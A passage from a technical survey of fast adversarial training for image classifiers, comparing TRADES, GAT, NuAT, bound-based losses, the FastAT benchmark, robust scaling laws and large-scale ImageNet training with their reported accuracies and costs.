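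$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left( p(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta) \right).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network assigns to the image $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k / q_k)$, is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The first term trains the network to classify clean images. The second term penalises changes in the network's output under attack, and it doesn't use the correct label.

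The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy. For example, with two classes, a network might give the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 under attack. Its clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. A second network that always outputs 0.5 for each class has a clean loss of 0.69 and no divergence. With $\beta = 1$, the first network has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.69. With $\beta = 6$, its total rises to 1.46, so the second network does better, although it is useless as a classifier. Raising $\beta$ therefore pushes training towards outputs that change little under attack, even if they fit the clean images less well.

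TRADES takes slightly more computation than PGD training. It needs a multi-step attack to find the largest divergence, and the attack has to start from a random point because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image. The weight update uses both the clean and the altered image, so $K$ steps need about $K + 2$ passes, compared with about $K + 1$ for PGD training.

In You and Lee's experiments on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained with ten-step TRADES scored 82.11% on clean images and 50.16% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.53% and 48.33% for ten-step PGD training. Part of TRADES's earlier apparent lead came from weak testing. Qin and colleagues noted that its reported robust accuracy of about 55% fell to about 52.5% under their strongest attack. They also failed to get competitive results with TRADES on ImageNet.

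### GAT and NuAT: the same idea with one step

Guided Adversarial Training (GAT) and nuclear-norm adversarial training (NuAT), which Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues proposed in 2020 and 2021, combine an output penalty with a single-step attack. GAT compares the network's class scores $z$ instead of its probabilities:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \left\| z(x') - z(x) \right\|_2^2.$$

Abad Rocamora and colleagues write $x'$ as a random corner of the permitted region, where every pixel has moved up or down by $\epsilon$. GAT also adds the squared difference to the loss that its attack is meant to raise. As with TRADES, the gradient of this term is zero at the clean image, so the attack needs a random start.

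NuAT puts the score differences for a whole batch into a matrix, with one row per image, and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

$$\lambda \left\| Z(X') - Z(X) \right\|_*.$$

If the scores of all the images shift in the same direction, the matrix has one nonzero singular value. If shifts with the same total squared size are spread evenly over ten directions, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large. NuAT's penalty therefore uses information about the batch that GAT's separate penalties don't use.

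GAT and NuAT each need one pass for the attack and about two for the weight update, plus a forward run for the clean scores. Neither needs second derivatives. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, You and Lee measured accuracy under AutoAttack of 47.96% for GAT and 47.70% for NuAT, close to the 48.33% for ten-step PGD training. On CIFAR-100, GAT scored 22.87%, NuAT 18.79% and PGD training 24.22%, so NuAT was much further behind PGD training on the dataset with more classes.

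### The quadratic upper bound loss

GAT's squared penalty needs a weight $\lambda$ that someone has to tune. You and Lee derived a similar penalty whose weight follows from the cross-entropy loss itself. Let $z$ be the scores for the clean image, $\Delta$ the change in the scores under attack, $p$ the clean probabilities, and $y$ a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The derivation has three steps:

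1. Taylor's theorem writes the loss under attack as the clean loss, plus $\Delta \cdot \nabla_z L$, plus $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$. The matrix $H$ holds second derivatives with respect to the scores, at some point between $z$ and $z + \Delta$.
2. For cross-entropy, the gradient $\nabla_z L$ is simply $p - y$, which needs no extra backward run.
3. The absolute values in row $j$ of $H$ add up to $2q_j(1 - q_j)$, where $q_j$ is the probability of class $j$ at that intermediate point. This is never more than $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so no eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}$ either.

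Together these give

$$L(z + \Delta) \le L(z) + \Delta \cdot (p - y) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|\Delta\|_2^2.$$

Training minimises the right-hand side instead of the loss on the altered image. The attack that produces $\Delta$ stays the same, so the new loss can be used with many existing methods.

The bound can be loose. Suppose two classes have clean scores of 2 and 0, and the first is correct. If an attack changes the scores to 1.5 and 0.5, the true loss is 0.31 and the bound is 0.37. If the attack swaps the clean scores, the loss is 2.13 and the bound is 2.60. If it adds 2 to both clean scores, the probabilities and the loss stay the same, but the bound rises by 2. The quadratic term therefore also discourages harmless changes, which may be one reason the method tends to lower clean accuracy. The remedy from You and Lee is to start with the bound and shift gradually to the usual loss, by an equal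 amount each epoch.

The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Base method | Usual loss | Bound throughout | Bound fading out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32% / 43.34% | 71.13% / 38.48% | 72.90% / 39.31% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% / 45.17% | 80.76% / 47.00% | 80.77% / 46.60% |
| GradAlign | 82.93% / 45.75% | 79.75% / 47.33% | 81.83% / 46.74% |
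| ELLE-A | 82.14% / 43.52% | 77.60% / 45.51% | 80.96% / 45.55% |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48% / 48.41% | 80.45% / 48.35% | 81.56% / 48.58% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.53% / 48.33% | 80.24% / 49.91% | 82.78% / 49.02% |

The bound added 1.5 to 2 points to several methods and almost nothing to FGSM-PGI, which already starts from saved perturbations. The bound requires scores for clean inputs as well as altered ones, which adds about one pass per batch. For N-FGSM on a wide network, training time rose from 3.44 to 5.04 hours. This 47% increase is close to the 50% expected from going from two passes to three. The relative increase is much smaller for PGD training, which already takes eleven passes.

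The exact gains are uncertain because the N-FGSM baseline varies between experiments. In their comparison of perturbation budgets, You and Lee report 48.98% for N-FGSM with the usual loss at 8/255. This is almost 4 points more than in the table above for the same dataset and architecture, a difference twice the gain from the bound. At 16/255 they report 34.97% for N-FGSM, well above the 24.48% for ten-step PGD training, whereas de Jorge and colleagues had measured only 19.0% for N-FGSM. The improvement for PGD training is more convincing because its baseline was nearly identical in both experiments.

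Random-start FGSM training got worse. You and Lee suggest that its perturbations are often poor, so the bound smooths the loss around the wrong points. A collapse during training could also explain the result. You and Lee kept the network from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, and its clean accuracy of about 71% is typical of a network saved early, before a collapse. Either way, the bound holds only for the perturbation that the attack found, so a low value does not limit the loss at other points in the budget.

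### When a flat loss is misleading

The same weakness affects the other penalties. Each one makes the loss flatter or the output steadier at the points where it is computed, but the network may still be fragile elsewhere. CURE is computed along one direction, GradAlign at one random point, and GAT and NuAT at the result of one attack step. In the degenerate solution to FGSM training, the loss is low at exactly the points the attack generates, and a penalty computed at the same points may not prevent this.

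In the clearest example, Qin and colleagues used only LLR's linearity penalty to train two CIFAR-10 networks, one with a single search step and the other with two. The one-step network reached 93.03% accuracy on clean images but 1.6% under the multi-targeted attack. With two steps, robust accuracy was 44.50%. Since the penalty was the same, its success depended on how well the search found the places where the loss curved.

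GAT fails in a similar way at large budgets. In tests by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, a network trained with GAT at 16/255 scored 78.52% on clean images and 0.54% under AutoAttack. Adding ELLE-A's penalty, which uses random points rather than those the attack produces, raised robust accuracy to 13.83%, although the results varied widely between runs.

Random points are harder for a network to exploit, but they also reveal little of the curvature an attacker can use. Suppose the loss of a CIFAR-10 network curves in only one direction, spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values. Two random points within the budget typically differ by about $0.8\epsilon$ along that direction, while an attacker who moves every pixel the right way travels about $55\epsilon$. The effect of curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the attacker can produce an effect several thousand times larger than ELLE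 typically measures. A large penalty weight can compensate on average, but a few random samples may still miss the start of a collapse. GradAlign also relies on a random point, and it collapsed in Zhao and colleagues' runs at 16/255.

CURE penalises curvature in a single direction, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated total curvature from 100 random directions and found that it also fell during training. Increasing PGD from 20 to 100 steps lowered the wide network's robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients left it at 44.5%, so there was no sign of gradient masking. Qin and colleagues later measured 37.57% for a published CURE network under their multi-targeted attack, which shows that CURE did make the network robust, although the original tests were somewhat too weak.

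A flat loss at the image itself is much weaker evidence. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness through gradient masking. You and Lee support their method with plots that show flatter losses, but each plot covers only the gradient direction and one random direction around a single image. Their measurements of the largest curvature at 1,000 test images are better evidence, but these also cover only the loss close to each image.

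A loss that is linear across the perturbation budget can still be steep, so linearity alone does not make a model robust. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GradAlign with clean images instead of FGSM examples, robustness did not improve significantly. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports that, in experiments with a simple network, high local linearity appeared sufficient but not necessary to prevent catastrophic overfitting during FGSM training.

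## The methods compared on equal terms

Many of the lower-compute methods differ from each other by less than the almost 4 points that separate You and Lee's two results for N-FGSM. Ranking them requires experiments that vary only the training method, and scores taken from separate papers usually differ in other ways too.

### Networks, attacks and extra data

A wider network usually raises robust accuracy whatever the training method. Wang, Wang and colleagues report 51.20% under AutoAttack for PGD training on CIFAR-10 in *Supplementary Material of Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, using a wide network that took 1,397 minutes to train. You and Lee's ResNet-18 reached 48.33% with ten-step PGD training. A single-step method that scores 50% on a wide network would therefore beat PGD training if compared with You and Lee's ResNet-18, but not if compared with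 the wide network.

The choice of attack can also reverse a ranking. Pan and Yao compared LIET with PGD training plus weight averaging. LIET scored higher under 50-step PGD (55.97% to 54.17%) but lower under AutoAttack (49.99% to 50.49%). Pan and Yao also note that leading entries on public leaderboards increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images, which makes it hard to tell how much the training method contributed.

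### Early stopping

Late in PGD training, accuracy on attacked test images falls even though the loss on the training images keeps decreasing. This is called robust overfitting, and *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports it on every dataset tried. The table gives accuracy under PGD at the best epoch and averaged over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Budget | Best epoch | End of training | Points lost |
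|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

On CIFAR-10 the peak came shortly after the learning rate first dropped, at epoch 100. Rice and colleagues also tried schedules that lowered the learning rate more smoothly, but the networks still overfitted and none reached as high a peak.

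These results undercut many claimed improvements on PGD training. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which researchers generally considered a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from ordinary PGD training by keeping the network from the best epoch. When they reran TRADES, it scored 55.9% at its best epoch and 49.4% at the end of training, so the published TRADES result had also depended on an early checkpoint. They concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains from almost all recent changes to the algorithm.

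They also tried other remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the weights, cutout (which hides part of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). None did significantly better by itself than early stopping.

Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch by its accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates the result. The sampling error on 10,000 images is about half a point, so this selection can't explain a fall of 8.2 points. But the 0.2-point lead over TRADES is smaller than that error, so the two methods are best regarded as tied.

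Stopping rules explain only part of the disagreement between papers. Even at the end of training, Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had higher robust accuracy than the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported, though Rice and colleagues used a shorter attack. *Bag of tricks for adversarial training* looked for other causes by comparing the code behind tens of papers. The TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Their code also differed in the attack's random start and in how batch normalisation worked during the attack. On CIFAR-10, small differences like these could change robust accuracy by 5 points, enough to hide the effect of a new method or be mistaken for one.

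### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to remove these differences. They rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase and used each to train networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with three random seeds and no extra data. Every run lasted 100 epochs, with a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that rises and then falls smoothly. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the network was a ResNet-18, or a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet.

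They held back 1,000 training images from the CIFAR datasets and 2,000 from Tiny-ImageNet. After training, they kept the network from the epoch with the best accuracy on those images under ten-step PGD. This gives every method early stopping without using the test images to choose the epoch.

The CIFAR-10 table below shows some of the methods. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the three runs. The last column gives the extra training time per extra point of AutoAttack accuracy, both relative to FGSM training.

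| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Seconds | Extra seconds per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 | |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 | none |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 1,979 | none |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 1,941 | none |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64% ± 0.38 | 1,824 | none |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 5,612 | 338 |
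| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 | 48 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 | 73 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 703 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 | 381 |

FGSM-RS-CS is random-start FGSM training with ConvergeSmooth, a method for making training converge more smoothly. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give its algorithms in *Supplementary Material for "Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence"*.

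### What an extra point costs

Plain FGSM training is a poor baseline because N-FGSM scores 10.5 points higher with no extra training time. Compared with N-FGSM, LIET takes about 300 extra seconds for each point it gains, and PGD with weight averaging takes about 1,870. GradAlign takes nearly three times as long as N-FGSM and gains 0.22 points, which is well within the variation between runs.

The last half point takes the most time to gain. Going from LIET to PGD with weight averaging takes 4,422 more seconds and gains 0.50 points, or 50 test images. That is almost two and a half hours per point. The gain is probably real, since it is more than three times the standard deviation of either method, but few projects would choose to spend the extra time on these networks.

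Small differences in the time column don't reliably show which method is faster. N-FGSM does everything that FGSM training does and also draws random noise, yet it finished 55 seconds sooner. LIET took 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2,344 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images of the same size. Timings therefore seem to vary by about 10% for reasons unrelated to the method. FGSM-RS-CS has the shortest time on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it took 23% longer than random-start FGSM training, so its lead on CIFAR-10 is probably due to chance.

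### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

Some of the best methods on CIFAR-10 did badly on the datasets with more classes. FGSM-PCO, from Wang and colleagues, is a single-step method that treats preventing collapse as two nested optimisation problems. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, with peak GPU memory on Tiny-ImageNet in the last column.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Memory |
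|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 4.56 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 4.56 GB |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 6.76 GB |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.52% | 19.97% | 11.24% | 13.84 GB |
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% | 6.57 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 18.57 GB |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 4.61 GB |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 6.58 GB |
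| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 4.56 GB |

NuAT was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it was the least robust method in the table. Its clean accuracy there was only 26.63%, so it failed to train well. FGSM-PCO and GAT were also less robust than plain FGSM training on Tiny-ImageNet, but they kept high clean accuracy, 59.67% and 57.33%, compared with 44.80% for LIET. Their balance between clean accuracy and robustness favoured clean accuracy.

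Poor tuning may explain much of NuAT's failure. Pan later built a method around the same nuclear-norm penalty, combined with a squared penalty like GAT's. With a nuclear-norm weight of 4.0, the value that worked on CIFAR-10, this method scored 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet. Lower weights raised these scores to 27.15% and 20.47%. Pan did not retune NuAT itself, but the result suggests that NuAT could have scored higher in the benchmark with a different penalty weight.

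On CIFAR-100, LIET also had lower clean accuracy, at 50.47%, compared with 57.62% for PGD with weight averaging and 56.61% for FGSM-PGI. FGSM-PGI's robust accuracy was only 0.35 points below LIET's, and it classified about 6 more clean images in every hundred correctly, so it would be the better network for most uses.

However, FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, four times as much as FGSM training. Storing one perturbation for each of about 100,000 images takes roughly 4.9 GB at four bytes per number, so the extra 14 GB is about what three such sets would need. FGSM-PGI's memory use grows with the size of the dataset, while LIET uses almost the same amount of memory as FGSM training.

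Larger images changed the relative training times too. ELLE took 1.5 times as long as FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet. The second ratio is close to the 2.5 expected from counting ELLE's gradient passes, presumably because the larger images left the GPU little spare capacity. GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than the 28,573 for PGD with weight averaging, and was less robust. LIET matched PGD's robustness in 40% of the time.

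### What weight averaging did to the ranking

Without weight averaging, PGD training scored 44.33% on CIFAR-10, 3.4 points below N-FGSM. Averaging the weights added 73 seconds and raised the score to 50.49%, so the lower score is not good evidence that a single noisy step trains a more robust network than a multi-step attack. The gain of 6.2 points is about four times the gap between the best and eighth-best single-step methods, which are within 1.5 points of each other.

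It therefore matters a great deal which of the other methods used averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied it to every method, along with label smoothing. But they list PGD training both with and without averaging, so plain PGD must be an exception. The memory figures suggest that it is the only exception among the simplest methods. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training used 1.30 GB, while PGD training with averaging, FGSM training, random-start FGSM training and N-FGSM all used 1.39 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain PGD used 4.47 GB and the rest used 4.56 GB. Pan also describes the benchmark's FGSM score as the result of averaging.

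PGD with weight averaging is therefore the fair baseline for the fast methods. No method in the benchmark is clearly more robust than this baseline. LIET leads it by 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is less than the variation between runs, and is slightly behind on the two CIFAR datasets. The best single-step methods are nearly as robust as the baseline, and on CIFAR-10 they take 37% to 42% of its training time.

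The six-point difference probably overstates the effect of averaging itself, because the plain PGD result looks unusually weak. Ten-step PGD training on the same architecture reached 48.33% in You and Lee's experiments, 4 points higher. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the benchmark's plain PGD network had 48.35% accuracy, close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues measured after robust overfitting and far from their 56.8% at the best epoch. The benchmark protocol should have kept the best epoch, but its smooth learning-rate schedule may have lowered the peak, as such schedules did in Rice and colleagues' experiments. Using the same schedule for every method makes the comparison consistent, but that schedule may still suit some methods better than others.

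The number of attack steps is also uncertain, because Pan and Yao do not give it in their description of the training settings, but the timings allow a rough estimate. PGD training took 3.48 times as long as FGSM training. If each attack step takes 77% as long as a full training pass, as in Shafahi and colleagues' timings, seven steps would give a ratio of 3.6 and ten steps a ratio of 4.9. Seven fits better, but work common to both methods, such as loading images and testing the network after every epoch, would lower both ratios, so ten steps remain possible.

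### How checkpoint selection rescues FGSM training

FGSM training's score of 37.28% is surprising because the method usually ends with almost no robustness, and it also collapsed in Pan's runs with the benchmark's settings. The benchmark still reports a fairly robust network because the averaged weights stay robust for longer than the current ones and the protocol selects the network from the best epoch. The network's clean accuracy of 69.17%, the lowest in the CIFAR-10 table, also suggests that it comes from early in training.

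Training with FGSM for 100 epochs and keeping the final weights would probably produce a network with robust accuracy near zero. Relative to zero, LIET takes only 12 extra seconds per point of robust accuracy gained, and PGD with weight averaging takes about 100. Much of the benchmark's result for FGSM training is therefore due to a good safety check.

The check takes little compute. Ten PGD steps on 1,000 images take 10,000 gradient computations, compared with 98,000 for an epoch of FGSM training on the remaining 49,000 images. A smaller check can also work; Wong and colleagues used a single training batch for early stopping.

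Selecting networks by their accuracy under ten-step PGD can also pick the wrong one. Two CIFAR-10 runs of Pan's combined-penalty method collapsed without weight resets. The networks selected from those runs had about 92.5% accuracy on clean images and about 25% under 50-step PGD, but only about 7.5% under AutoAttack.

### Variation between runs

One of ELLE's three CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark seems to have collapsed in the same way. If the other two runs scored about the same as each other, the average and standard deviation imply that they reached about 47% under AutoAttack and that the collapsed run reached about 3%. The same calculation for the 50-step PGD test gives 52% for the two good runs and 37% for the collapsed one.

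Random-start FGSM training shows a milder version of this problem. Its average of 43.09% and standard deviation of 5.33 points are consistent with two runs at about 46% and one at about 37%, in which case the average describes none of them well. FGSM training also scored about 37%. The lower-scoring run probably collapsed early, and the selected network probably came from before the collapse.

Such failures became more common on the harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.39 points. N-AAER, which adds a penalty to N-FGSM, scored 47.38% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, it scored 8.74% in Pan's later table, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. Pan and Yao's own Tiny-ImageNet table does not include N-AAER.

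Three runs are also too few to show that a method is stable. The small standard deviations for LIET, FGSM-PGI and PGD with weight averaging are more convincing because they appear on all three datasets, but they still come from one codebase and one set of training settings.

Networks that do not collapse tend to fail on the same images. Pan tested 16 such networks with AutoAttack on 500 images and compared them using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average between pairs was 0.82. Much of this agreement comes from some images being harder than others, since a ranking by difficulty without an attack reached 0.79. A collapsed network scored only 0.386. These results make it less likely that the leading methods are exploiting some weakness in AutoAttack, and suggest that they have learned broadly similar defences.

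### The benchmark's authorship and the weight-reset result

Pan, the benchmark's first author, also led the work on LIET and three related methods in the benchmark that start from perturbations shared across images. These four are among the eight most robust single-step methods on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao have released their code and results, so others can check them. But researchers know their own methods best, and the shared training settings may happen to suit those methods.

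In separate experiments, You and Lee also found FGSM-PGI level with ten-step PGD training, GAT and NuAT slightly behind, and random-start FGSM training well behind. Their absolute scores were mostly 1 to 2 points lower than the benchmark's. These results support the benchmark's broad grouping of the methods, though their tables do not include LIET.

Pan's weight-reset method, which returns the weights to their running average after a drop in robustness, later scored 50.45% ± 0.20 on CIFAR-10 over four runs. This was level with PGD with weight averaging, but a run took 1.05 hours instead of about two. The method scored 0.46 points higher than LIET and took about 1,200 seconds longer.

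On CIFAR-100 the method scored 27.15%, ahead of LIET's 26.64% and the 26.90% of PGD with weight averaging. This lead depends on tuning, because with its earlier penalty weights the method averaged 26.10%, below both. Pan found the better weights by trying a range of values and reported the trials as AutoAttack accuracy, which the protocol measures on the test images. The other methods' scores came from the benchmark, without a new search for better settings. The half-point lead over LIET could easily shrink if LIET were tuned the same way.

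## Larger models, more data and pretrained starting points

Training the most robust networks takes far more compute than the ResNet-18 runs in Pan and Yao's benchmark. A shortcut that works on ResNet-18 might fail at larger scale, or might matter less than network size and data. Many projects could avoid training from scratch by starting from a network that someone else has already made robust.

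### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has too few images for this, so they used images from generative models, which learn to produce new pictures resembling those in a dataset. They trained wide networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using TRADES with a ten-step attack. Each training run used nearly every image only once.

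The laws also take the quality of the generated images into account. The measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when the statistics of the generated images match those of real ones. For perfect images, one of the fitted laws is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and $L$ is the TRADES loss on the test set. Larger networks and datasets shrink the first two terms, but the third stays. With the best generator in the study, which had an FID of 1.65, the third term rises to about 0.56. A separate fit converts loss to robust accuracy, as roughly $1.26 - 0.75L$. Even unlimited compute would therefore give at most about 84% with that generator, and about 90% with perfect images.

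Progress towards these limits is slow because the exponents are small. Making both the network and the dataset ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute but shrinks the first two terms by only about 42%. For the largest network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, this would add about 4 points of robust accuracy.

That network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, equivalent to 10,000 epochs of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images, and training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. By the paper's count, each training step took nine times as many operations as an ordinary one. This is fewer than the number of passes per step suggests, because an attack step takes less computation than a full pass.

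Part of the improvement came from dividing the compute better between network size and training data. The previous record, 70.69%, came from a network with 267 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated that this network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. They used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and reached 71.59%. According to their scaling laws, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the generated images are good.

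The study used ten attack steps throughout, so it doesn't show whether single-step training scales equally well. Single-step training could use much less compute. In the study's units, a TRADES training step takes as much work as 27 forward passes, while an N-FGSM step would take about 5 (two for the attack and three for the weight update).

### The predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time about 3,000 years.

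They also had three members of the research team and GPT-4 try to classify the altered versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some showed nothing recognisable, while others looked like a different animal or vehicle. On 32×32 images, a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a picture shows, which it is not supposed to do. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

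The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The human figure comes from three people and from images made to fool one network. People also misclassified about a tenth of the same images before the attack, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 points of human error. The predicted ceiling also depends on the form of the scaling law. Another version that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted has a minimum loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87%. The evidence for slow progress is stronger than for any exact ceiling.

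### The leading networks on RobustBench

In April 2026, the 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The second entry adds an extra operation to the same trained network. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the extra operation reduced its score to 73.10%. The 79-million-parameter network was third. On CIFAR-100, the leader scored 42.67% after training with 50 million generated images.

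The leaderboard doesn't list training compute, but it does show how much data matters. The best CIFAR-10 network trained without extra or generated images used a wide architecture and scored 58.09%. A much smaller PreActResNet-18 scored 58.50% with 100 million generated images, and another scored 56.66% with 1 million. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a similar network without extra data scored at most 50.49%. This gap of 6 to 8 points is several times larger than the differences among the leading single-step methods, although the training settings also differed.

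Older fast methods are near the bottom of the leaderboard. Free training scored 41.47%, random-start FGSM training 43.21%, GradAlign 43.93% and YOPO 44.83%. These entries used only the original training images and mostly short training schedules, so their low ranks are weak evidence of how well the methods would do with more data.

### Generated images and the test set

Pan and Yao object that huge numbers of generated images blur the boundary between the training and test distributions, which could make robustness estimates too optimistic. They cite earlier work that reports this bias.

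*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) shows that generated training images help more when they resemble real ones. The researchers sorted 6 million generated images into ten groups by how easily a trained network could tell them from real images, then trained a ResNet-18 on each group together with the CIFAR-10 training images. The group that was hardest to tell from real images gave up to 4 points more robust accuracy on the test set than the easiest group.

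This result fits the objection, but it would also occur if the network learned more from realistic images. A generator trained only on the training set can't copy the test images directly, but it can still learn the peculiarities of CIFAR-10. A network trained on its output might then do worse on photographs from elsewhere. Testing the leading networks on newly collected photographs, or retraining them without the generated images closest to the test set, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

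Adding real photographs from the web also improves robustness on ImageNet. The benefit of extra data on CIFAR-10 is therefore unlikely to come entirely from imitating the test set, although some bias is still possible.

### Saving compute on ImageNet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, tested single-step attacks on much larger networks. Their method, AdvXL, has two stages:

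1. Train for a long time on images shrunk to 112×112 pixels or less, usually with a one-step attack.
2. Train briefly on full-size images of 224×224 pixels with a three-step attack.

They tested each shortcut on a ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Shrinking the images in the first stage cut the compute by three quarters and lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage doubled the compute and left robust accuracy at 52.5%.

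The second stage took about 60% as much compute as the first and raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using the same compute for a longer first stage worked much worse. Using a one-step attack in the second stage, as in the first, gave a robust accuracy of 50.6%, so the extra attack steps added about 2 points.

These savings allowed Wang and colleagues to train on far more data. In the table, compute is relative to the smallest run, and image counts include repeats in the first stage.

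| Network | Source of images | Images seen | Compute | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 1 | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 256 million | 3.4 | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 256 million | 11.4 | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 17.6 | 62.2% |
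| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 53.2 | 68.2% |

ImageNet-21K is a larger version of ImageNet with about 13 million images. LAION-400M and DataComp-1B contain web images with captions. On ImageNet alone, the largest network was no more robust than the middle one, although it used more than three times the compute. It was more robust only when it was trained on more data, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 scaling laws.

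Their largest network had about a billion parameters and trained on DataComp-1B. It scored 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for the previous best, and took about 16 times as much compute. They estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have increased the compute by another factor of 20. Single-step attacks can therefore save compute at large scale, at least at 4/255 and with a short multi-step stage at the end. Plain FGSM training had already proved stable on ImageNet at 4/255, so the result is weaker evidence that single-step attacks would work at 8/255.

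Later work also uses short attacks. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) describes 50 epochs of ImageNet training with two-step PGD, chosen to balance compute and stability. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a similar schedule to CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Over three stages, they raised the image size from 112 to 224 to 336 pixels and the number of attack steps from two to three to four.

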